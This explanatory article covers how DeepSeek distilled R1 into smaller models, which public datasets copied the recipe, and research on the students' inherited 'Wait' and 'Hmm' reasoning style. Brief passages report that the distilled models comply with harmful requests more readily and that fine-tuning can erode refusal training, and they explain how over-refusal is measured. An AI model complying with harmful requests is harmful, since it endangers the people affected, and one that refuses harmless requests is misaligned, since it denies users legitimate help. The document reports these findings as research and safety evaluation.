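# Inherited reasoning style and safety in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

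## What are the R1-distilled models, and how were they made?

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In January 2025 DeepSeek released it for anyone to download, along with six smaller models, the R1-distilled models, that it had trained to imitate R1's writing. They range from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), against 671 billion for R1, so they cost less to run. They write much like R1, with frequent use of "Wait" and "Hmm", and several research groups have found that they comply with harmful requests more readily than comparable chat models do. Whether they inherited the writing style and the compliance together depends a good deal on what DeepSeek put into the training data and which models it trained, and DeepSeek has published most of the relevant details.

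A language model produces text one token at a time; a token is a word or a piece of one. Pretraining on a very large body of text yields a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and hasn't been trained to follow instructions or to refuse. Developers usually train a base model further, on example conversations and human preferences, to get an instruct model, which answers questions but refuses some. R1 is a reasoning model, so before its final answer it writes out its working, called the reasoning trace, between a pair of think tags, often using thousands of tokens.

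Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Open Thoughts*, credit the publicly visible reasoning traces of R1 and a few other models with opening the way to training small reasoning models on the output of large ones. This is called distillation, and the stronger model is the teacher and the smaller one the student. In an older sense of the term, the student learns to match the teacher's full probability distribution at every token, but DeepSeek trained its students only on text the teacher had generated.

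### How R1 came to write as it does

DeepSeek has described the work in a technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* by Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), and in a September 2025 *Nature* article, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* by Guo, Yang and colleagues. DeepSeek first made a forerunner, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning (RL) directly to its own base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. In RL, the model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. DeepSeek rewarded only correct final answers and proper use of the tags. Researchers call this approach zero-RL because it involves no prior fine-tuning on example traces. R1-Zero became very good at competition mathematics, and partway through training it began to write "wait" and go back over its steps without having been shown how.

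R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. So DeepSeek started again from V3-Base and trained R1 in four stages. For the first, it gathered thousands of R1-Zero traces that reached correct answers. To make them more conversational, human annotators rewrote some, a language model rewrote more using those as examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then trained V3-Base on this small set. The second stage was RL on reasoning problems, with an added reward for keeping to one language. The third was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 800,000 examples, in which the model learns to predict each example response token by token. The fourth was another round of RL, which introduced rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

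The students later copied a voice that DeepSeek had partly designed in the conversational stage of R1's training. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the motive as mainly product-driven, because users find a first-person train of thought more engaging. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, whereas R1 writes "I". The paper also cautions that such vivid patterns mostly reflect DeepSeek's engineering choices and may inspire more trust than they warrant. The habit of re-checking emerged on its own during RL, but the chatty tone around it owes more to annotators.

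### The 800,000 examples

DeepSeek reused the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage to train the students. The exact count in *DeepSeek-R1* is 804,745: 395,285 in mathematics, 211,129 in code, 10,124 in science and engineering, 10,395 in logic and 177,812 general. DeepSeek rounds this to 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others. The first four categories add up to somewhat more than 600,000, probably because DeepSeek counts some software-engineering examples as non-reasoning data.

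For the reasoning part, DeepSeek used rejection sampling, generating several responses to each prompt and keeping only the correct ones. When a rule could not check an answer, DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3, its ordinary instruct model, to compare the answer with a reference. It also removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. These filters were for correctness or legibility, not safety, which is unsurprising because the collection was mostly mathematics and programming.

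The general part covers writing, factual questions, translation, role-play and questions about the model itself. DeepSeek reused some of V3's training data, and for some tasks it prompted V3 to write a trace before the answer. It told V3 to write these traces in short paragraphs and a conversational tone, paying close attention to the user's needs, including unstated ones. The conversational style therefore also appears outside mathematics. In one published example, the user requests a short poem with a set last line, and the trace opens with "Okay, I need to help the user", with "Hmm" in the next sentence. DeepSeek lists no category for harmful requests or refusals, though the reused V3 data may well contain some.

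The traces in the reasoning part came from a checkpoint (a saved state of a model in training) taken after the first round of RL, before R1 was finished and before the harmlessness training in which DeepSeek rewarded safe responses. Elsewhere, *DeepSeek-R1* describes the samples as generated with R1, and most later papers repeat this. That description is accurate enough for discussing style but less reliable for discussing refusals, since the model the students learned from had not yet had harmlessness training.

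For that stage, DeepSeek trained a separate reward model on 106,000 prompts whose responses were labeled "safe" or "unsafe", and used it to score R1's whole output, including the reasoning trace. Preference rewards of this kind were used only in the last 400 of the round's 1,700 steps. DeepSeek fine-tuned the distilled models without any RL because it wanted to show what distillation could do alone. It acknowledges in its report that adding RL could have made them substantially better.

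### The loss function

Fine-tuning adjusts the student's parameters to make a number called the loss as small as possible. Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, y_T for the tokens of the trace followed by those of the answer. The loss on one example is then

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for the student's parameters, and p_θ is the probability that the student gives to the token that actually comes next in the teacher's text. A token to which the student gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum. One to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Training nudges the parameters so that the teacher's next token becomes likelier, at every position in turn.

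The training loss treats the style of a reasoning trace the same way as its mathematics, as one of DeepSeek's published training examples shows. The problem asks for the whole number n that makes a certain minimum sum a whole number too. The trace derives the formula √(n⁴ + 289), followed by a comment that this looks too simple and a re-check that finds no mistake. Then comes "Wait, 17² is 289," a fact the calculation had already used correctly. In the loss, "Wait" contributes one term of the same form as each token of "289". Mathematical and stylistic tokens have equal weight, whether or not a re-check found a mistake. If anything, training pushes the student harder towards "Wait" at the start, because a student that does not yet write this way gives the word a low probability, and low probabilities produce the largest corrections. The student also learns the contrast between the trace and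 the final answer, which presents the same solution in neutral textbook prose with no hesitation.

Because the sum runs over tokens, long examples count for more than short ones. The code examples average about 7,400 tokens, the mathematical ones about 6,100, and the general ones 1,400. Multiplying these averages by the number of examples gives a total of roughly 4.3 billion tokens. The general examples make up 22 percent of the examples but only about 6 percent of the tokens, and that 6 percent contains most of the ordinary conversation in the training data, including any refusals. Some training software averages within each example first, which would give long and short examples equal weight. DeepSeek does not say which method it used.

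DeepSeek trained the students for two or three passes over the data. This takes little compute by the standards of the field, and it worked very well on reasoning tests. On AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, the 1.5-billion-parameter student solved 28.9 percent of the problems and the 32-billion-parameter one solved 72.6 percent, while GPT-4o, then a leading chat model from OpenAI, solved 9.3 percent. DeepSeek also ran RL for over 10,000 steps on the same 32-billion-parameter base model, without distillation, and that model solved 47.0 percent. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B* ranks the 14-billion-parameter student fifth among the 105 models tracked at its release. It has since fallen to 139th of 257.

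### Where each student started

DeepSeek made the students by fine-tuning existing models from two families, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. A student's starting checkpoint is the exact model it was fine-tuned from.

| Student | Starting checkpoint | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | base, specialised in mathematics |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | base, specialised in mathematics |
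| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | base |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | base |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | base |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | instruct |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B (May 2025) | Qwen3-8B-Base | base |

The model in the last row came later. In May 2025 DeepSeek released an updated R1, called R1-0528, and fine-tuned a small model from the newer Qwen3 family on its traces. This model's teacher and training data differed from those of the original six, so results for them may not apply to it, or the reverse.

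Secondary sources do not always agree about these checkpoints. NVIDIA lists Llama3.1-8B-Instruct as the base of the 8-billion-parameter Llama student, but DeepSeek's own model card lists Llama-3.1-8B. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* also lists Llama-3.1-8B and links to Meta's page for the base model, which should settle the question. The confusion is understandable because DeepSeek's "Base Model" column includes an instruct model, and the article says that the students outperform their "original instruction-tuned counterparts", which a quick reader could take to mean the models they started from.

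Only the 70-billion-parameter Llama began as an instruct model, because Meta had not released a base version of Llama 3.3. The 8-billion-parameter student and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were both trained from the same base model. Meta trained its instruct model to refuse, while DeepSeek trained the student mostly on mathematics and code, so the student never had Meta's refusal training to lose. Comparing the 70-billion-parameter student with Llama 3.3 Instruct does show a model before and after distillation. However, DeepSeek trained that student with the lowest learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of the six, two fifths of the rate it used for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. For that reason alone, the larger student may have kept more of the original model's behaviour.

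### The open datasets

DeepSeek released the distilled models but did not at first release the 800,000 examples used to train them. Other groups set out to build public equivalents of that dataset, and many of the safety findings concern models trained on those equivalents. The datasets' names can be misleading because datasets from the same project may have different teacher models.

| Dataset | Examples | Who wrote the traces |
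|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos-17K | 17,000 | R1 |
| OpenThoughts-114K | 114,000 | R1 |
| OpenThoughts2-1M | about 1 million | mostly R1 |
| OpenThoughts3-1.2M | 1.2 million | QwQ-32B |
| s1K | 1,000 | Gemini |
| s1K-1.1 | 1,000 | R1 |

The OpenThoughts project grew out of Bespoke-Stratos-17K. Its first large release, OpenThoughts-114K, has 89,000 questions in mathematics, 20,000 in code, 4,000 in science and 1,000 puzzles. The project checked the mathematical answers by matching and the code by running tests, and dropped traces that ended in a wrong answer. This recipe is close to DeepSeek's, but without the general conversation. The next release, OpenThoughts2-1M, took 600,000 of its examples from OpenR1-Math, part of an effort by the company Hugging Face to reproduce R1 openly.

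The third release, OpenThoughts3-1.2M, used a different teacher. Guha and colleagues ran more than a thousand controlled experiments on how to build such a dataset, most of them with R1 as the teacher. They found that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, was a better teacher than R1, although QwQ scored lower on the target tests. They therefore used QwQ to generate all the traces in the dataset. The model they trained on it, OpenThinker3-7B, is not distilled from R1, unlike models trained on OpenThoughts-114K.

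The s1 project, led from Stanford, chose 1,000 hard questions and first collected reasoning traces for them from Google's Gemini. For version 1.1, it kept the questions and had R1 answer them. The two datasets are unusually useful for research because they have the same questions but different teacher models.

The OpenThoughts project also used a different starting model from DeepSeek's. OpenThinker3-7B and the models in the project's experiments were fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already learned to refuse. If one of them refuses less than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the fine-tuning removed some of that learned behavior. This conclusion is harder to draw for DeepSeek's own smaller distilled models.

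### How researchers measure refusal

A model refuses harmful requests because its developers trained it to. Typically they fine-tune it on such requests paired with suitable refusals, then use RL to reward safe responses, as DeepSeek did in R1's last stage. The learned tendency to refuse is stored in the same parameters as everything else, and further training can disrupt it. Guo and colleagues warn that fine-tuning a public model could compromise its built-in protections.

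To test the disposition, researchers send a model harmful prompts and have a judge, now usually another language model, label each response safe or unsafe. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe response, so lower is safer. The safety rate is the share that get a safe response, so higher is safer. Many papers report an ASR for plain requests as well as for prompts designed to trick the model.

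The safe and unsafe rates add up to 100 percent only if refusals are counted as one or the other. In its own test of R1, DeepSeek put 1,120 questions in Chinese and English to several models and had GPT-4o sort the responses into unsafe ones, safe ones that engaged with the question and gave suitable warnings, and bare rejections. Without the external filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service, R1 gave 25.2 percent unsafe responses and 5.6 percent rejections, which leaves 69.2 percent safe. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 gave 9.0 percent unsafe responses and 50.4 percent rejections, which leaves 40.6 percent safe. If refusals count as safe, as they do in most studies of the distilled models, o1 scores higher than R1, by 91.0 percent to 74.8, but R1 scores higher if only the engaged answers count.

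DeepSeek treats rejections separately because it considers a warning with some information more helpful to users than a flat refusal. A related concern is over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it looks harmful, such as a question about how to kill a stuck process on a computer. A model that refused everything would have a perfect ASR of zero but be useless. Some test sets, such as XSTest, therefore mix harmful prompts with harmless ones that resemble them, and a low ASR means little without the refusal rate on the harmless ones.

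## Which of R1's verbal habits did its students pick up?

The R1-distilled models picked up a few of R1's habits, which appear in almost all of their traces. They restate the problem in the first person, usually after "Okay" or "Alright". They hesitate with "Hmm" and "maybe", interrupt themselves with "Wait", and check answers that are already right. Reflection markers are words such as "Wait" and "Hmm" that signal a re-check or a change of course.

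*From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) prints an abridged trace for an easy problem, converting the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates (distance from the origin, and angle). The point lies three units straight up, so the answer is (3, π/2). The trace opens with "Okay, so I need to convert the" and tries to find the angle from its tangent, 3/0, but breaks off with "Wait, division by zero? That's undefined." This interruption is useful because the formula fails for points on the vertical axis. The trace soon reaches the right answer, then checks it twice without changing it, first with "Wait a minute, let me visualize this to ensure I'm correct" and then with "But wait, just to make sure, let me think about another approach".

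The students' training data contained plenty of second-guessing. In one code example in *DeepSeek-R1*, the task is to write a Python class that stores words with their definitions and looks them up, which takes ten lines. The trace has three sentences that begin with "Wait", one each about capital letters, quotation marks and empty strings, and none of them leads to a change in the code.

### Counting the word "wait"

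Zhu and colleagues found that "wait" is the most common marker in the R1 series, and most counts focus on it. Kou, Hou and colleagues made the largest count in *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), which compared 120 released or final models. They had the models solve problems from MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, and divided the number of times "wait" occurred by the number of tokens generated. Their program counted every "wait", with or without a capital or a comma, so nobody had to judge whether it introduced a real re-check.

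R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wrote the word "wait" 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens, or about ten times in a trace of 3,000 tokens. Qwen2.5-32B, the base model DeepSeek made it from, wrote the word less than 0.01 times per 1,000 tokens, which is less than once in thirty texts of that length. The student also copied the word's usual position and form. In its output, 89 percent of occurrences begin a sentence, and 87 percent have the exact form "Wait," with a capital and a comma.

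DeepSeek's other students used the word at similar rates. R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote it about 4.8 times per 1,000 tokens, but Kou and colleagues did not measure its base model, so their data don't show whether distillation raised the rate. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen student wrote it 3.77 times and the 1.5-billion-parameter one 5.04 times. The differences between these rates are not very informative, because the smallest student's rate drops to 3.65 when responses that hit the length limit are excluded, and sampling settings can change a model's rate a great deal.

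Models trained on the open datasets show the same increase. OpenThinker-7B, which the OpenThoughts project trained on R1's traces, went from 0 to 4.05, and Bespoke-Stratos-7B went from 0 to 3.19. Both started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so ordinary instruction training had not taught them the word either. Kou and colleagues' main table has no model trained on the 1,000 R1 traces of s1K-1.1, but other experiments show that a set of that size can pass on the habit.

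The full set of models, grouped by how their developers trained them, looks like this:

| How the model was trained | Median "wait" per 1,000 tokens | Models with the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-RL, starting from a base that lacked the word | 0 | 1 of 18 |
| Fine-tuning on traces, starting from a base that lacked the word | 3.54 | 13 of 14 |
| Post-training of a base that already used the word | 3.77 | 9 of 9 |
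| RL on a model that already used the word | 4.23 | 9 of 9 |
| Various, with no public base to compare | 4.24 | 4 of 4 |

The contrast between the first two rows is the main result. The 18 zero-RL runs started from nine base models in the Qwen2.5, Mistral and Qwen3 families, and RL raised their accuracy on MATH-500 by a median of 42.9 percentage points. Part of that gain arises because some base models score badly under the prompt templates used in RL. But the trained models clearly learned to solve more problems, and 17 of the 18 did so while almost never writing "wait".

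In their main text, Kou and colleagues count a trace-trained model as having the habit at 0.5 occurrences per 1,000 tokens, but a zero-RL run at only 0.05. Using either cut-off for both groups would widen the gap slightly. At 0.5, 13 of 14 trace-trained models and 0 of 18 zero-RL runs would have the habit, and at 0.05 the counts would be 14 of 14 and 1 of 18.

### One base model, two kinds of training

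Several groups have trained Qwen2.5-32B in different ways, which allows a closer comparison. Kou and colleagues measured the following models, all built on it:

| Model | Training | MATH-500 accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | none (base) | 35.8% | under 0.01 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | zero-RL | 91.4% | under 0.01 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo-32B | zero-RL | 83.8% | 0 |
| DAPO-32B | zero-RL | 76.4% | under 0.01 |
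| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SFT on R1's traces | 89.5% | 3.25 |
| QwQ-32B | initial fine-tuning, then RL | 89.6% | 4.42 |

Open-Reasoner-Zero and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B are about equally accurate, but Open-Reasoner-Zero wrote "wait" only four times in 2.4 million tokens. A model evidently doesn't need the word to do well on these problems, and training it to do well doesn't usually make it use the word.

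Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, compared the same three zero-RL models with a student of their own. They had R1 write one solution to each of 920 problems from the AIME competitions of 1983 to 2023, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B for five passes on all the solutions, including the roughly 15 percent with wrong answers. They then counted three groups of words in the models' solutions to the 2024 competition. The "anthropomorphic" words include "okay", "hmm", "wait", "hold on", "perhaps" and "maybe". The logical connectors include "but", "however", "therefore" and "alternatively". The third group is words from ordinary mathematical writing, such as "define", "denote" and "simplify".

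The student's word use closely resembled R1's. Anthropomorphic words were frequent in both and almost absent from the zero-RL models, which resembled the base model. The student also used far more connectors than the zero-RL models, especially "but" and "alternatively". The student and the zero-RL models used mathematical words about equally often, so they differed mostly in the language around the mathematics.

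On one problem, for example, DAPO-32B starts with "To approach this math problem step by step" and continues under numbered headings, while the student starts with "Okay, so I need to find" and soon adds "Hmm, that sounds a bit complicated". Length does not explain the difference. The student averaged about 14,000 tokens per solution on AIME 2024, but Open-Reasoner-Zero averaged about 10,000 and still worked through numbered steps, reaching Step 37 in one solution.

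Hu and colleagues also tested whether the student had learned only a vocabulary by blocking its most distinctive words, including "wait", "perhaps", "alternatively" and "but". In at least one solution, the student switched to Chinese where it would have changed course, writing the Chinese for "but wait a moment". Hu and colleagues used GPT-4o to count changes of approach on AIME 2024. The student averaged 7.9 per solution before the ban and 4.4 after it, still more than the zero-RL models. Its accuracy fell from 61.2 to 50.3 percent.

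These results suggest that the students learned to reconsider as well as to say "wait", but the counts of changes of approach are weaker evidence than the word counts because they depend on GPT-4o's judgment. Kou and colleagues compared two other language-model judges with human labels on 60 sentences from a different model. One judge's labels showed revisions falling from 26.0 to 12.9 percent of sentences during training, whereas the human labels showed a rise from 1.3 to 15.9 percent. The other judge agreed with the human labels. GPT-4o's counts may well be sound, but it's hard to be sure without a similar check.

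### Exceptions, and an attempt to plant the word

NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B is the only trace-trained model that did not adopt "wait", writing it just 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens. It starts sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. Kou and colleagues give rates of 98.3 and 28.1 per 1,000 for these two words. If the unit is tokens, "but" makes up about a tenth of the model's output, which seems too high. The exact figures may therefore be unreliable, but the model's preference for these words over "wait" is clear enough.

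NVIDIA trained this model on traces from R1-0528 rather than the original R1. Kou and colleagues take the exception as a sign that students copy whichever markers their traces contain. That is plausible, and counting the markers in R1-0528's traces would test it directly. If it is right, DeepSeek's later student, R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, may also sound different from the original six.

General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B is the exception among the zero-RL runs. Its base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After RL, it wrote the word 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly in real self-corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." A larger Qwen3 base trained with the same recipe stayed just below the cut-off, and Kou and colleagues' own RL run on the 4-billion-parameter base ended at 0.03 per 1,000. They suspect that the habit was latent in this base because Alibaba had raised the share of reasoning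 and synthetic text in Qwen3's pretraining data. It is unclear whether those data included reasoning traces.

Most of this evidence is observational, since the models differ in their data and training recipes as well as in whether they learned from traces. Kou and colleagues therefore also tried to teach a model to use "Wait" by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the base of DeepSeek's smallest student, on 512 correct traces with sentences that open with "Wait,". Afterwards it wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. With only 64 traces the rate was 1.60, so a very small amount of fine-tuning is enough to teach the habit.

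Kou and colleagues then ran 400 steps of RL with rewards for correct answers. They had predicted that "Wait," would become more frequent, but it disappeared, with no occurrences in 3.1 million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0 to 77.6 percent. The rate still fell from 7.45 to under 0.01 when they raised the response limit from 3,072 to 8,192 tokens and looked only at finished responses, which makes length a less likely explanation. Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the lower limit and received no reward, so RL favoured shorter responses and might have cut "Wait," along with everything else.

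RL would not necessarily remove the habit from R1's students. In two public R1-distilled models that had further RL, DeepScaleR-1.5B and Light-R1-14B, "wait" became slightly more common among finished responses, rising from 3.65 to 4.07 and from 2.79 to 3.21, respectively. The planted traces were short and used "Wait," only to open sentences. DeepSeek's students learned from 800,000 examples, in which the word at least sometimes led to a useful check. Either difference could explain why their habit lasted.

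### The "aha moment" and where R1 got the word

R1-Zero is the best-known model that seemed to pick up "wait" through RL alone, which is odd if zero-RL so rarely produces the word. *DeepSeek-R1* shows an intermediate version of R1-Zero working on an equation with nested square roots. Partway through the algebra, it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." and starts over. DeepSeek presented this as the model discovering how to rethink, and "aha moment" became associated with the idea that RL creates reflection.

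DeepSeek supported the example with counts of ten reflective words chosen by three experts, including "wait", "mistake", "however" and "check". Their total rose five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. However, these were raw counts, and responses became much longer after DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, so part of the late rise may be due to length. Length alone can hardly explain how "wait" went from nearly absent to common.

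The way RL assigns credit helps to show what is in dispute. For each problem, DeepSeek sampled 16 responses from R1-Zero and gave response i the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the 16 responses. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The correct responses then score about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. The same score applies to every token in a response, so a "Wait" in a correct solution becomes likelier whether or not it helped. A word that appears in none of the responses gets no such push. RL can therefore multiply a word that the base model already uses now and then, but it has little to work with if the base model practically never uses it.

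Critics of the "aha moment" argue that reflection was present before RL. Kou and colleagues cite earlier work that found self-reflection in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. Zhu and colleagues ran a small test with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which they treat as the base of the student model R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, although DeepSeek lists the math version of Qwen2.5-1.5B as the base. The base model reflected in 0.6 percent of cases on its own, and in 18.6 percent when given the student's reasoning up to the point where the student had written "wait". The student reflected in almost all cases. In the only spontaneous example they print, the base model marks its reflection with "Reconsider", so a model may reflect without writing "wait".

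There is also good evidence that RL can make a model write "wait" more often if it already uses the word. The base version of OLMo-3, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, writes it about 5 times per 1,000 tokens, and zero-RL raised that rate to 12.7. Zero-RL also raised the rate in Xiaomi's MiMo-7B from 4.95 to 6.62. The effect depends on the training recipe, since Kou and colleagues' own RL run on the OLMo-3 base lowered the rate slightly.

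The rate of "wait" in DeepSeek-V3-Base would settle the matter for R1-Zero, but *DeepSeek-R1* does not give it. The paper does report that the base model's web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model was trained on a significant volume of reasoning traces, though DeepSeek says it did not add synthetic text deliberately. Those OpenAI answers may not be the source of "wait", because the base model's knowledge ends in July 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and earlier chat models seldom interrupted themselves. The word could also have come from ordinary mathematical discussion on the web.

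R1-Zero may also be a real exception. It is about 21 times the size of the largest of the 18 zero-RL models, which has 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained it for 10,400 steps of 512 responses each, about 5.3 million in total, so even a very rare word had many chances to appear in a correct solution. The 18 runs show that zero-RL seldom introduces "wait" in small models, but they don't show whether it did so in R1-Zero. Whatever the word's origin in R1-Zero, the students learned it from R1's traces.

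Less is known about "Hmm" and "Okay", since neither is among DeepSeek's ten words. The published R1-Zero excerpt begins like a textbook, with "To solve the equation", while the mathematics example from R1's training data begins "Alright, so I'm trying to solve this problem". One excerpt from each is weak evidence, but the difference fits DeepSeek's account that annotators made the traces more conversational before R1's training.

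### How far the counts reach

The counts cover only the words on a researcher's list, so they can miss places where a model reconsiders a step without using one. They also come almost entirely from mathematics in English. Kou and colleagues tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B more widely and found that it wrote "wait" 3.37 times per 1,000 tokens on primary-school word problems, 6.04 times on AIME 2025, and 4.10 times on university-level questions in physics, chemistry, biology and engineering. The habit therefore extends beyond competition problems, where it is most noticeable. But none of these test sets consists of harmful requests, and the rates may differ when a student considers whether to refuse.

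### Base models that already write "wait"

In January 2025, frequent use of "Wait" in a model built on Qwen2.5 was a good sign that its developers had fine-tuned it on reasoning traces. It is a much weaker sign in newer models, because developers now include such traces in the training data for base models.

OLMo-3 shows the change most clearly because its developers released checkpoints from every stage of training. During ordinary pretraining, the model wrote "wait" at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. The rate was 4.03 after mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data that included reasoning traces, and 4.94 in the finished base model. In a small sample of the new occurrences, human experts labelled 15 out of 27 as real reflections. The previous generation's 7-billion-parameter base model, OLMo-2, had a rate of 0.16, and its later versions did not use the word at all.

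The OLMo-3 base model writes "Wait" more often after an error than after correct work. Kou and colleagues gave it partial solutions, some correct and some with an inserted arithmetic error. The model wrote "Wait" within two sentences after 47 percent of the faulty solutions and 20 percent of the correct ones. After RL, the figures were 74 and 25 percent. A base model can thus learn from its training data to use the word and, to some extent, when to use it, before anyone has trained it to answer questions.

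Other recent base models write it too. The rate is 4.95 in MiMo-7B-Base and 4.18 in Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B-Base, both pretrained partly on reasoning data. All four Qwen3.5 base models that Kou and colleagues tested also write it, at rates from 0.93 to 1.96. These rates are lower than those in R1's students but at least ninety times the rate in Qwen2.5-32B.

The frequency of "wait" is also weak evidence of which teacher a model had. QwQ-32B uses the word 4.42 times per 1,000 tokens, which is within the range of DeepSeek's own students, and developers also distill from QwQ's traces. For a student built on a newer base, researchers would have to count the word in the starting checkpoint's output before attributing any of its use to R1. The original Qwen students are easier to interpret because the Qwen2.5 base models that Kou and colleagues tested hardly ever used it.

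## Do the copied phrases do any reasoning?

Models distilled from R1 write "Wait" very often, but word counts can't show what function the word serves. One view is that distillation teaches a useful procedure, in which the student tries an approach, checks it and switches if it fails, and that the copied phrases help organise these steps. Another is that the student copies how reasoning looks, including expressions of doubt that have no effect on what follows. The distinction also matters for safety, because a student that really re-checks its work could in principle notice when it is agreeing to something harmful.

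The evidence mostly suggests that the students learn a procedure and that the exact words are largely unnecessary. But they apply the procedure with less judgement than R1 does, and some small models get stuck repeating it.

### Traces that imitate R1

Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, tested how much a student gains from traces that only imitate R1's style. They first studied 16,710 successful R1 traces from Bespoke-Stratos-17K and sorted the phrases that signal a change of direction, which they call pivots, into four kinds:

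| Kind of pivot | Examples | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Realization | "Wait", "Oh" | noticing a mistake or oversight |
| Verification | "Let me check" | testing a result |
| Exploration | "What if", "Another approach" | trying something else |
| Integration | "Now I see how" | drawing earlier ideas together |

The average trace had 93.5 pivots in 2,713 tokens, and 96.1 percent of the traces had at least three of the four kinds. The total is on the high side because the search patterns counted an ordinary "Therefore" as an integration pivot, and integration pivots are by far the most common kind.

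Lippmann and Yang then prompted GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, to use these pivots and to backtrack as much as possible. They gave R1 and GPT-4o up to five attempts at each of the same 31,586 questions in mathematics, science, logic and code, and kept only traces with correct answers. They matched the two datasets in size, at 18,242 examples each. GPT-4o's traces closely resemble R1's in form, with an average of 89.1 pivots and 2,101 tokens, compared with 93.4 and 2,521 for R1.

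They fine-tuned three instruct models on each dataset. They also trained the same models on GPT-4o's traces with the final answers replaced by wrong ones, and on R1's questions and answers without the traces. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training data | Llama 3.2 3B, MATH500 | Ministral 8B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-32B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-32B, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 52.8 | 76.8 | 16.7 |
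| R1's traces | 68.4 | 78.2 | 89.0 | 53.3 |
| GPT-4o's imitations | 64.2 | 77.0 | 83.4 | 46.7 |
| Imitations with wrong answers | 48.2 | 62.8 | 80.2 | 26.7 |
| Answers without traces | 40.6 | 56.2 | 78.8 | 20.0 |

Training on the imitations raised Qwen2.5-32B's MATH500 score by 6.6 points, just over half the 12.2 points it gained from R1's traces. The two smaller students gained nearly as much from the imitations as from R1's traces. Much of the benefit of R1's traces therefore does not depend on R1 having written them.

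The AIME results are stranger because the student outperformed its teacher. GPT-4o solved only 5 of the 30 problems (16.7 percent), even with the special prompt, while the student trained on its traces solved 14 (46.7 percent). The sample is small, but the student can hardly have learned that much mathematics from GPT-4o. More likely, training on the traces helped it make better use of what it already knew.

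Lippmann and Yang do not claim from the wrong-answer result that style alone improves reasoning. They had GPT-4o-mini replace only the final answer, so the traces still contain correct reasoning up to that point. The experiment shows that students can learn from a trace whose last line is false, but it does not test nonsense written in R1's style. For Qwen2.5-32B, the difference between 80.2 and 78.8 is only seven problems out of 500, which could easily be chance. The smaller students show a clearer gap of about seven points. Their reasoning may be better than their scores suggest, because they learned to end sound derivations with wrong answers and only the final answer is graded.

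Lippmann and Yang don't include a comparison with correct GPT-4o solutions in ordinary textbook style, so it is hard to separate the benefit of the pivots from the benefit of long worked solutions in general. They also define style broadly enough to include the length of a trace and how often it backtracks, which other researchers might call method.

### Damaging the words or the order of the steps

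Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, separated the words from the method more directly. They took 4,618 correct mathematics traces, damaged them in several ways, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each resulting set. The traces came from QwQ-32B-Preview rather than R1, so the results apply to R1 only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable, since training the same student on 17,000 R1 traces also worked well, raising its AIME 2024 score from 16.7 to 56.7 percent.

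| Training traces | Average on four mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Correct and undamaged | 66.3 |
| Traces that reached wrong answers | 63.1 |
| 70 percent of digits randomised | 62.0 |
| All digits randomised | 2.7 |
| All reflective keywords removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the written solution | 49.5 |
| All steps swapped for steps from other problems | 44.5 |

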